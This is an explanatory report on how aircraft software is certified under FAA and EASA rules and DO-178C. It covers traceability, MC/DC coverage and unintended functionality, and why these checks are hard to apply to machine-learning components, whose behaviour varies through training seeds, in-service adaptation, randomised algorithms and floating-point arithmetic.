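# Certifying learning components that are not deterministic: transparent design and the absence of unintended functionality

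## How aircraft software is approved

Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that a product complies with the safety rules that apply to it. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both agencies certify aircraft, not software, and examine the software as one aspect of the aircraft, as Cofer noted in *DO-178C* (2012), a conference talk on the main software standard.

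For decades, people have written aircraft software line by line. Manufacturers now also want components that learn their behaviour from data. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists vision-based navigation, obstacle sensing and speech-to-text among the candidates. Particular parts of the approval process are hard to apply to such components, and identifying those parts requires knowing how an ordinary aircraft program is approved.

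### From the rule to the standards

The American rules for airliners are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule change in force since 26 September 2024, revised the two sections most relevant here. Section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. Section 25.1309 requires equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety to "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". Much of the literature still follows the older wording, "intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition", which appears in the FAA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2013). EASA has matching sections. Vidot and colleagues summarize them as requiring a system on board to do its intended job safely in every operating and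 environmental condition that its makers can foresee.

According to the FAA's guidance on section 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), those conditions cover the whole normal operating envelope in the flight manual, any changes to that envelope in abnormal or emergency procedures, and the surroundings an airplane can reasonably expect to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and rain. Passenger entertainment and similar conveniences do not have to work, but they must not harm the aircraft or the systems that keep it safe, whether they are working or not.

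The rules specify the outcome an applicant must achieve but not the method. An applicant therefore needs a means of compliance, which is a method, often an industry standard, that the authority accepts for showing that a rule is met. For software the key document is the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), in which the agency recognises the standard DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. Most applicants choose DO-178C and must then follow it in all applicable respects. Anyone who prefers another method must persuade the authority that it is good enough.

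DO-178C is one of four standards that are used together. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how they relate to each other.

Work begins with a safety assessment, which ARP4761A covers. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, consider what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and grade the consequences. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft and systems, then governs how those findings become requirements and an architecture, with backup channels, monitors and built-in tests where the hazards require them. Finally, the engineers allocate requirements to individual items. DO-178C applies to software items and DO-254 to complex electronic hardware. SAE International publishes the first two standards, and the American body RTCA publishes the other two. The European body EUROCAE publishes an identical version of DO-178C as ED-12C.

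Before programmers start work, other people decide what the software must do and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

### Levels of rigour

That second decision assigns a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development has to be. Each of the five levels, A to E, corresponds to a class of failure condition. For most of these classes, the FAA's guidance sets a maximum average probability per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the life of every airplane of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

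| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much more work for the crew; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
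| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |

Each number quantifies a phrase. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen even once in the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", meaning that it may happen a few times in that span. The FAA began attaching numbers to these phrases in 1982, when designers were adding more systems that the aircraft depended on to survive, and it still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. In addition, no single failure may be capable of causing a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

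A component's level depends on what it is used for. Luettig and colleagues trained a component to recognise which lamp or other device is connected to an aircraft computer. They treat it as level A when it serves the emergency lighting and as level D when it serves the ordinary cabin lights.

### Why software has no failure rate

In the table, the probability of less than once in a billion hours applies to the failure condition, an aircraft-level event to which pumps, wiring, sensors and software may all contribute. It is not a failure rate for level A software. Engineers can take a pump's failure rate from experience and use it in the calculation, but DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software.

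The reason lies in the distinction FAA guidance makes between a failure and an error. A failure occurs when a part that worked stops working as intended. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Software does not wear out, so its problems are nearly always errors that were present at delivery and appear when particular inputs trigger them. A second pump protects against the first one breaking, because two pumps seldom break by chance in the same hour, but a second computer running the same program offers little protection because it contains the same mistake. *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), a primer from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, acknowledges that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a rate for such mistakes.

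A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is hard to confirm by measurement because it corresponds to one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* works through the arithmetic for the Airbus A320 family, which has flown some 10⁸ hours. If the chance of catastrophic failure in any one hour is *p*, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, ten times worse than the target, the fleet would have about a 37% chance of a clean record over 10⁸ hours. At 10⁻⁹ the chance is about 90%, so a clean record does little to distinguish the two rates. Rushby concludes from that record alone that the rate is probably no worse than 10⁻⁸. The odds of another 10⁸ clean hours are about even, and there is very little ground for confidence about the 10⁹ hours the fleet might still fly. Any stronger belief has to rest on something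 other than the flying record, and a new aircraft awaiting approval has no such record.

Exhaustive testing can work for a simple device with a handful of functions. For integrated systems, the FAA accepts that it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system and neighbouring systems, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

Development assurance fills the gap by relying on rigour in place of a number. It is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected their errors. DO-178C turns this into a list of objectives whose length depends on the software's level. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, Holloway counts 71 objectives at level A, the most demanding, 69 at level B and none at level E. In a preliminary sort of the 71, Holloway found only 21 that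 seemed to bear directly on whether the finished software is correct. Another 36, about half the list, seemed to bear on how much confidence that conclusion deserves, and 14 supplied context.

The approach has two weaknesses that matter more when the software is of a new kind. The first is that DO-178C contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make software safe or, as Cofer remarks, why particular objectives apply at particular levels. Holloway thinks the record of the standard's predecessor, DO-178B, is good, but points out that it is hard to predict whether this success will last without knowing the reasons for it. Engineers whose new technology cannot meet an objective also find it hard to propose an equivalent when the objective's purpose was never written down.

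The other is an assumption that Holloway had to infer from the text. DO-178C deals with correctness, the match between software and requirements. Correctness differs from safety because a program can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. The standard assumes that a correct program will not contribute to unsafe conditions as long as the safety assessment is adequate, the requirements given to the programmers include everything safety needs, and the safety engineers analyze any requirements the programmers add.

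### What nobody asked for

Cofer writes that developers must show that aircraft software implements its requirements "and nothing else", with "no surprises".

Unintended functionality is anything a system can do that is not in its requirements, and its visible effect is unintended behaviour. Suppose a programmer gives a flight computer a maintenance mode so that technicians on the ground can move a control surface by typing commands. The final requirements do not mention the mode, but the code stays in. The software passes every test of its requirements, because none of those tests covers the mode. Then, in flight, an unusual sequence of inputs switches it on. Nothing has broken. The computer is running its program exactly as written, and the hazard was in that program from the start.

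In a closely related case, the FAA specifically tells developers to protect against anyone inadvertently enabling software loading during flight. The function itself is legitimate, since it lets mechanics load new software on many airborne computers without removing the unit. Developers usually guard against leftover code in general by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and looking for code that the tests never exercise. Both checks depend on there being code whose purpose a person can recognise.

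### Components that learn

A neural network has very little code of that kind. It is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and applies a fixed formula to the result. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they largely determine what it does. The same arrangement of units could detect runways or drones, depending on their values.

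Those values come from training and are not written by hand. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common case, supervised learning. The developers collect pairs (*x*, *u*) of an input and the right answer, such as a camera image and the position of the runway in it. The network computes a function *h*_θ(*x*), where θ stands for all the parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts θ to reduce that distance. The resulting parameters fit the examples, but that does not show how well the network will work on images outside the collection.

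A frozen model finishes training before it enters service, and its parameters do not change afterwards. The FAA calls this "learned" AI. An adaptive component, which the FAA calls "learning" AI, keeps changing its parameters in service. A runway detector would normally be frozen, so that it has the same parameters on every flight. A flight controller that retunes itself when the airplane responds differently from usual is adaptive. Delseny and colleagues limit their study to learning that ends before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification, and Vidot and colleagues set the same limit.

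The word "deterministic" often causes confusion in this field because people use it in two senses. In the strict sense, a system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same. The internal state matters because many ordinary programs have memory. An autopilot that keeps track of recent altitude errors may give two different commands at the same altitude and still be deterministic. People also use the word loosely to mean "conventional", that is, not based on machine learning. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, records both uses in its glossary and notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware may well be deterministic in the strict sense. Delseny and colleagues call learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. That contrast fits how a model is developed, but it doesn't reliably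 describe how the finished model behaves in flight. A deterministic model can still be unsafe, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

The approval method requires a full description of the software's behaviour, written in advance, and a program that engineers have checked against that description before anyone depends on it. Luettig and colleagues observe that the process assumes systems designed by humans. A trained component fails the first condition, because no one can describe every way a runway may look in every light and weather. Developers instead supply a large collection of images and, as Vidot and colleagues put it, bet that the data will complete the requirements. An adaptive component also fails the second condition, because next month it may control the aircraft with parameters that nobody has examined. Vidot and colleagues expect the rules to stay the same for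 models trained before installation. However, the standards beneath those rules do not yet give applicants a complete way to show that a learned function does what the aircraft needs and nothing that endangers it.

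## What evaluators expect: a readable design in conventional code

In 2015 NASA published *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study of the obstacles to certifying adaptive software for civil aircraft. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, who worked at the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, surveyed the learning and self-adjusting algorithms then available and looked for the certification problems each kind would raise.

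*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of safety methods for machine learning in cars, summarizes earlier work that sorted the problems of certifying adaptive and AI algorithms into four groups. The hardest problem is writing comprehensive requirements, which describe the software's behaviour completely. The requirements must also be verifiable, but engineers may not know at design time which outputs should count as a pass, and it is unclear how to apply measurements meant for ordinary source code to AI algorithms. Certification also requires a documented design. Developers of adaptive algorithms have seldom kept the necessary records, and many AI algorithms come from scattered open-source contributors, so an applicant would have to reconstruct the records afterwards.

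Regulators expect applicants to present "a transparent design and a conventional implementation". A design is transparent if an evaluator can follow it and relate it to the requirements. A conventional implementation is ordinary code, in a language such as C or Ada, in which the programmer can say what each line is for. Documentation alone does not make a design transparent. An evaluator given a neural network's layout, its training images and all its weights would still be unable to work out from them when the network will mistake a taxiway for a runway.

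Bhattacharyya and colleagues connect this expectation to unintended functionality. Novel algorithms are harder to understand and therefore to trust. Adaptive systems are also often nondeterministic, which makes it harder to show that they do nothing unintended.

The study's remedies are tentative. In a conference paper published under the same title that year, Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer strategies that "may make it possible to overcome these challenges". Cofer, one of those colleagues, later worked on an approach that avoids the need for transparency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an architecture that surrounds the learned component with conventional monitors that can take over from it.

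### What the standard requires and what evaluators add

Paragraph 6.1d of DO-178C, which Cofer quotes, makes part of this expectation explicit. Verification must show that the finished program satisfies its requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", but it does not have to prove that absence. The companion document DO-248C, which answers common questions about the standard, gives this confidence as one reason for measuring which code the tests execute.

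Cofer charts the verification objectives of DO-178B, most of which DO-178C kept. Several of them depend on transparency, although it is not listed as an objective itself. Reviewers must confirm that the design is accurate, consistent and verifiable, that the code complies with it, and that both conform to standards the developer has set in advance. DO-178C suggests that those standards might restrict recursion (a routine that calls itself) and deeply nested conditions, among other things, because both make a program hard to follow.

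The standard does not require a conventional implementation either. A joint American and European committee revised DO-178B under terms of reference that required it to keep the objectives independent of any technology. The committee dealt with newer techniques in supplements, which can add, delete or change objectives for a particular method. Cofer lists supplements on object-oriented programming, design with executable models, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof, along with a separate document on the approval of software tools. A technique can therefore come to count as conventional once a committee agrees what evidence it should produce, but none of these documents covers machine learning.

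Evaluators are also used to conservative, readable designs. Rushby explains in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) that traditional practice calls for conservative design, such as a ban on dynamic scheduling, in which the computer decides during operation which task to run next. In a talk on what anyone can honestly certify about a product, the software engineer Parnas points out that the same algorithm can be written clearly or obscurely. If developers present software in a baffling way, he says, an evaluator can reject it "for that reason alone".

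Evaluators can take this position because the applicant has to persuade them. In Cofer's sketch of a typical submission, the applicant names the tool it used and explains why that tool is acceptable, says that it ran 1,000 tests and explains why 1,000 were enough, and then, "almost incidentally", reports the results. Most of the submission is explanation, which will not persuade evaluators if they cannot follow the design.

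No clause in DO-178C forbids a neural network, but an applicant who proposes one has trouble because the standard requires a specific series of increasingly detailed documents that training does not produce.

### From requirement to machine code

A simplified example shows what these documents contain. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Suppose software controls them, and a sensor on each main landing gear signals when that gear is carrying weight.

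| Document | What it contains in the example | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The spoilers shall extend after landing and shall never extend in flight. | The safety assessment covers this level |
| High-level requirement | If the crew has armed the spoilers, the software shall extend them on touchdown. | Agreement with the system requirement; accuracy, consistency and verifiability |
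| Low-level requirement | Set Extend to true when Armed is true and at least one of Left_Down and Right_Down is true. Otherwise set it to false. | Agreement with the high-level requirement; accuracy of any algorithm |
| Source code | `Extend := Armed and (Left_Down or Right_Down);` | Agreement with the low-level requirement and the software architecture; conformance to coding standards |
| Object code | The processor instructions that a compiler produces from the source code | Tests on the target computer against both levels of requirement |

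High-level requirements describe what the software must do as seen from outside. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Engineers also describe the software architecture, which divides the program into parts and defines how they exchange data. If programs of different levels share a computer, reviewers also check that the partitions between them prevent, for example, a fault in a cabin display from overwriting the spoiler program's memory.

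Traceability connects the documents through recorded links that run in both directions. A reviewer can start from a requirement and check that some code implements it, which reveals anything the programmers left out. The reviewer can also start from a line of code and look for the requirement that justifies it, which reveals anything they added. Programmers sometimes have a good reason to add a requirement that nobody gave them, such as a rule for handling a full memory buffer. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the safety engineers must analyze it.

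The chain can contain a lot of automation and still be readable. Cofer describes the development of a cockpit display system at Rockwell Collins. Engineers wrote the high-level requirements as English sentences and translated each into a logical formula, and independent reviewers confirmed that the formulas matched the sentences. The low-level requirements were graphical models. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, checked the models against the formulas. The design had five parts, one of which had about 10³⁷ states. The engineers checked 563 properties across the five parts and found 98 errors. Software then generated the source code from the models, and the team tested the code in the usual way.

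DO-178C lets mathematical proof replace some of the testing, but the applicant must still look for functionality that no requirement calls for. An applicant who uses proof this way must show that the analysis covers every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that no unexpected data flows or unused code remain.

### Testing a single decision

Test engineers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, because a test written to match a faulty line of code would pass despite the fault. The tests include both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as an out-of-range sensor value.

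The engineers also need to know when they have tested enough. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the industry relies on structural coverage partly because there is no statistical measure for software. Structural coverage is how much of the code the tests have exercised. The test team measures it by running its requirements-based tests while a tool records which parts of the program execute.

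How finely the tool must measure coverage depends on the development assurance level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision (a complete true-or-false expression) come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also considers conditions, the individual true-or-false inputs in a decision. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define MC/DC as a demonstration, by running the program, that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome of its decision.

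The spoiler decision has the form "A and (B or C)", where A stands for Armed, B for Left_Down and C for Right_Down. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A caused the change. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. According to LDRA, a seller of testing tools, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

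The extra tests catch real mistakes. Tests 1 and 2 alone produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B. But a program that ignored the landing gear and set Extend equal to Armed would pass both, and it would raise the spoilers in the air as soon as the crew armed them. Test 3 would catch this mistake. If the programmer had instead forgotten the right-hand sensor and written "A and B", test 4 would fail.

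A program can pass tests with full coverage and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of B and C is true. The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. But on an ordinary landing, with weight on both sides, the spoilers stay down. The four tests miss this error because none of them sets both B and C to true. An engineer working from the requirement would almost certainly test a normal landing and find the error. Coverage is therefore useful for checking tests that come from a good source, such as the requirement, but it is a poor basis for writing them.

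In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an interview with Wong, George Romanski of the certification company Verocel applies the same reasoning to test coverage. He wants developers to measure coverage with tests of the low-level requirements, because those requirements describe the intended behaviour. He warns that some tools test each function in isolation, which works for the function itself but leaves a large gap in the evidence about how functions pass data and control to one another.

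### How the checks find code nobody asked for

The leftover maintenance mode described earlier would be subject to two checks. A reviewer tracing the code back to the requirements would find none for the branch that handles typed commands. The test team would also notice the branch, because the tests derived from the requirements include no typed commands and the coverage tool would show that it never ran.

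MC/DC can find additions too small to form a branch. For example, a programmer in the spoiler project might have changed the line to `Extend := (Armed and (Left_Down or Right_Down)) or Bench_Test;` to raise the panels in the workshop. Bench_Test is false in all four tests, so the program passes them. The tests execute every statement and make the decision come out both ways, which would satisfy levels C and B. But they never show Bench_Test affecting the outcome, so they don't meet the level A criterion, and someone has to explain what Bench_Test is for.

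A gap in coverage does not always mean that the code is unwanted. NASA, in its software engineering handbook, gives four possible explanations, and Rapita Systems gives the same four with a remedy for most of them:

- **A missing requirement.** The code does something essential that nobody wrote down. The developers add the requirement and tests for it.
- **A missing test.** A requirement for the code exists, but no test exercises it. The developers write one.
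- **Extraneous or dead code.** The code has no requirement and the software does not need it. The developers remove it.
- **Deactivated code.** The code serves another configuration of the product, such as an aircraft with different engines. It may stay, but the developers must show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

DO-178C defines extraneous code as code that traces to no requirement. Dead code is extraneous code that was left behind by a development error and cannot run in any operational configuration. The maintenance mode and Bench_Test are extraneous but not dead, and they are dangerous because they can run. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* defines dead code more broadly, to include code that runs but produces a result nothing uses. A coverage tool would report such code as exercised, so a reviewer has to find it by asking what the result is for.

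The first explanation on the list also leaves a loophole. A developer who finds an unexplained branch can write a requirement for it afterwards, and the code will then trace to a requirement. This is harmless only if the safety engineers examine the new requirement as critically as they would have at the start. At level A, developers must also account for any object code the compiler added that matches no source statement.

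All these checks look for unintended functionality at a specific location. According to Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, unintended behaviour in current practice belongs to some identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code or an element of a model, which a reviewer can point to and the programmer can delete. Even in ordinary software, some unintended behaviour has no such location. For example, a formula may overflow for one rare combination of values even though every test has executed it. In a neural network, unintended behaviour normally has no specific location, because no single weight has a purpose that a reviewer could trace.

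Traceability would fail for a neural network even without any randomness. A frozen network that always gives the same answer still has no low-level requirement that explains any of its weights. Vidot and colleagues locate the loss in the link between requirements and implementation that makes a conventional design a "white-box" that people can look into. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) instead attributes the breakdown to nondeterminism, on the grounds that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output. Repeatability does matter for testing, since a passed test means less if the next run could turn out differently.

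### Correct software that is unsafe

Rushby's criticism of DO-178B is based on the gap between correctness and safety, which Holloway also noted. Engineers analyze safety by hand, using fairly high-level descriptions of the system. To guard against new hazards in the detailed design and code, DO-178B requires the implementation to match those descriptions exactly. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) therefore describes the standard as "about correctness, not safety".

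The spoiler program illustrates the difference. Suppose the crew arms the spoilers on approach and the left-hand sensor sticks at true. The software then raises the spoilers in the air, as its low-level requirement specifies. Every line traces to a requirement, all the tests pass and MC/DC is complete. The fault is in the requirement, which relies on a single sensor, and only the safety analysis could have found it.

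On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340-600 stopped for lack of fuel near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found certain tanks critically low, declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send commands over the aircraft's data network. Both had faults, and the system selected the one that could not send anything. Further backups stayed idle because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Rushby uses the incident to argue that a system can be in a bad state without breaking any individual software requirement, since each requirement covers only a small part of the system.

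Other evidence raises doubts about how much the extra work at level A achieves. Rushby cites a study that applied static analysis, which examines code without running it, to various level A and level B avionics programs. It found significant numbers of anomalies and no discernible difference in their rate between the two levels, although only level A requires MC/DC. The comparison does not establish how many of the anomalies could have endangered a flight. Rushby also offers an explanation consistent with MC/DC being useful. Some certification experts believe that its main benefit is better requirements, because tests written from requirements can reach every condition in the code only if the requirements are extremely detailed. Suppliers that write equally detailed requirements for both levels would get that benefit at both.

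The usual reply to Rushby is that conventional avionics have a good safety record, and Rushby largely accepts this. Rushby considers DO-178B "pretty good" at preventing bugs that violate requirements, and thinks similar standards work well in fields that change slowly, where each revision can incorporate lessons from the last. The reply still depends on the assumption Holloway identified, that safety engineers supply sound requirements.

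The record is less helpful for a new technology because it reflects everything the industry did, including habits that no standard demands. Rushby suspects that safety culture and conservative design deserve some of the credit. Outsourcing, off-the-shelf components and innovation are weakening both. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, adds that fast-moving fields innovate before they have gained the experience that standards need to incorporate. For adaptive systems, Rushby would rather have engineers analyze whether the implementation preserves safety than whether it exactly matches a specification, and support the safety claim with an explicit argument. Rushby considers it unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way of implementing software and then try to apply DO-178B to it.

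## Where nondeterminism enters a learning component

Test results are useful to a certification authority only if the software behaves in service as it did in the tests. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a NASA paper on learning flight controllers by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, gives this as a condition of approval under DO-178B. Several unrelated causes can make a learning component behave differently in service than it did in the tests, and engineers tend to call all of them nondeterminism. These causes act at different times and weaken different evidence.

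| Source | What varies | When | Evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The parameters that a training run produces | During development | Results from one model as support for another model, or for the training method |
| Adaptation | The parameters in use | In service | Tests that predate the latest change |
| Randomised algorithms | The output for a given input | Each time the algorithm runs | Any single test run |
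| Arithmetic and timing | The last digits of a result, and the moment it arrives | When the workload, program or processor changes | Tests on a computer other than the aircraft's |
| Noise | The input itself | Throughout every flight | The claim that the tests covered the inputs the aircraft will meet |

### Training

Training usually starts from small random weights. The training program then shuffles the examples, works through them in batches, and often alters them at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right. The hardware also causes some variation, because the fastest versions of some operations do not add numbers in a fixed order.

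Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these effects separately. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained it 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. All the sources had about the same effect. The networks were about 90% accurate, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point, but any two of them disagreed on about one test image in ten. Variation from the processor's software library alone, which changed the result of a single operation by 0.003% in one check, affected the results about as much as using new starting weights.

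Training magnifies even the smallest differences. Summers and Dinneen trained two networks that differed only in a single bit of one starting weight, the smallest change the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%. When they repeated this with a different weight each time, the finished networks varied nearly as much as if every source of randomness had been active.

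Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from training. They copied a partly trained network, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both in exactly the same way. A change early in training reliably led to a different solution, while the same change later did not. Summers and Dinneen had found that variation declined more slowly and was still nearly full when they held the first 50 of 500 passes fixed. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change.

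Developers can make training repeatable on a given type of processor by fixing the seeds, the numbers that start the random generators, and switching off library operations whose results vary between runs, which slowed training by about 15% for Summers and Dinneen. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that these controls do not carry over between types of graphics processing unit (GPU), the parallel chip that does most training, because different GPUs divide the same work differently. It also reports that the resulting models can match in accuracy and still make very different predictions.

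Repeatable training helps an investigator rebuild a model after an incident, but it matters less during a flight if the aircraft carries a frozen copy. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, under EASA's guidance, evidence about the finished model is preferred to reliance on the training environment. Applicants must still identify the training hardware and software and record how they produced each version.

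### Equal scores, different behaviour

Different training runs can produce networks that get similar scores on ordinary tests but are not equally safe, so similar scores do not show that variation between runs is harmless.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment with 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The spread depended on the kind of damage, and changes in brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

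The experimenters also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of images of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Two networks disagreed on 51% of these images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected because the networks got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and two wrong answers can easily differ. However, the networks' accuracy on ObjectNet varied by more than chance would explain, which was not true on ordinary images.

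That last finding agrees with *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), which showed that repeated training runs vary noticeably on a particular test set but very little on the wider population of images from which the test set came. Most of the variation in ordinary scores is therefore due to chance from testing on a finite sample, and for two-class problems a simple formula predicts its size. This is reassuring for a component that meets only conditions like those in its training data, but an aircraft will sometimes meet other conditions.

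Seeds also affect what can be proved about a network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ran a verifier on them, a program that tries to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image can change the network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points between networks. At one size of change, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the largest such standard deviation was 11.8 points.

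Ten small networks are a limited sample. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so a failure to prove robustness does not show that the network was fragile. A proof about one frozen network remains valid however networks trained from other seeds behave, but it does not support a retrained model or the training method in general. A developer also cannot simply keep the best of the ten, because on the Mars data a network's results on one half of the images sometimes predicted its results on the other half poorly, with a correlation as low as 0.31.

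Variation between seeds also makes models harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, calculates that developers need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another once they allow for this variation.

### Adaptation in service

An adaptive component keeps correcting its parameters after delivery. Jacklin and colleagues give the general form of nearly all such learning rules:

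new parameter = old parameter + *K* × error

Here *K* sets how fast the component learns. Suppose two aircraft leave the factory with the same software, a parameter of 1.00 and *K* = 0.1. One then records errors of 0.5 and 0.3, which bring its parameter to 1.08. The other records −0.2 and 0.1 and ends at 0.99. From then on, the same sensor reading can produce different commands on the two aircraft.

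Jacklin and colleagues accept that adaptive software behaves deterministically if it gets the same inputs from the same starting conditions. They object that nobody can guarantee those conditions, because a pilot may switch the adaptation on in mid-flight or the computer may restart. Learning that begins from a different point can settle on a different solution, even though nothing random has happened. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues conclude that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history. Ground tests cover only the histories that the testers thought to reproduce.

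### Randomised algorithms

Some algorithms make random choices as they run. A genetic algorithm, for example, might plan a route by randomly combining and altering candidate routes and keeping the best. Language models commonly sample each token (a word or part of a word), meaning they draw it at random from likely candidates.

Passing a test once is weak evidence that such a program will always pass it. If a route planner fails on a particular input once in 1,000 runs, it has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row on that input. Testers need either many runs and a requirement with an acceptable failure rate, or a way to remove the variation.

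Fixing the seed of a random number generator often removes the nondeterminism it introduces, because the generator is usually a formula that produces the same sequence from the same seed. But each number must also be used for the same decision every time. In a server that handles many requests together, a request may move to another position in the queue and receive a number meant for a different request. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for repeatable language-model output, prevents this by attaching the generator's state to the request instead of to the request's position in the queue.

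### Arithmetic

Computers cannot store most decimal fractions exactly. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, and the processor rounds the result of every addition to fit. The order of addition can therefore change the answer:

- `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` becomes `0.30000000000000004 + 0.3`, which gives `0.6000000000000001`.
- `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` becomes `0.1 + 0.5`, which gives `0.6`.

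Either line gives the same result however often the computer repeats it. The answer changes only when something changes the order.

On a parallel processor, the result of a calculation can depend on how much other work is waiting. Zhao and colleagues describe a chip with two processing units that has to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If this is the only sum waiting, the chip splits it between the units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If four such sums are waiting, it is quicker to give each unit whole sums, and the chip computes *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right. The two orders can give slightly different totals for the same four numbers.

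Neural networks often use shorter formats, which round more coarsely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change the rounded result. In a 32-bit format, both orders gave the same total.

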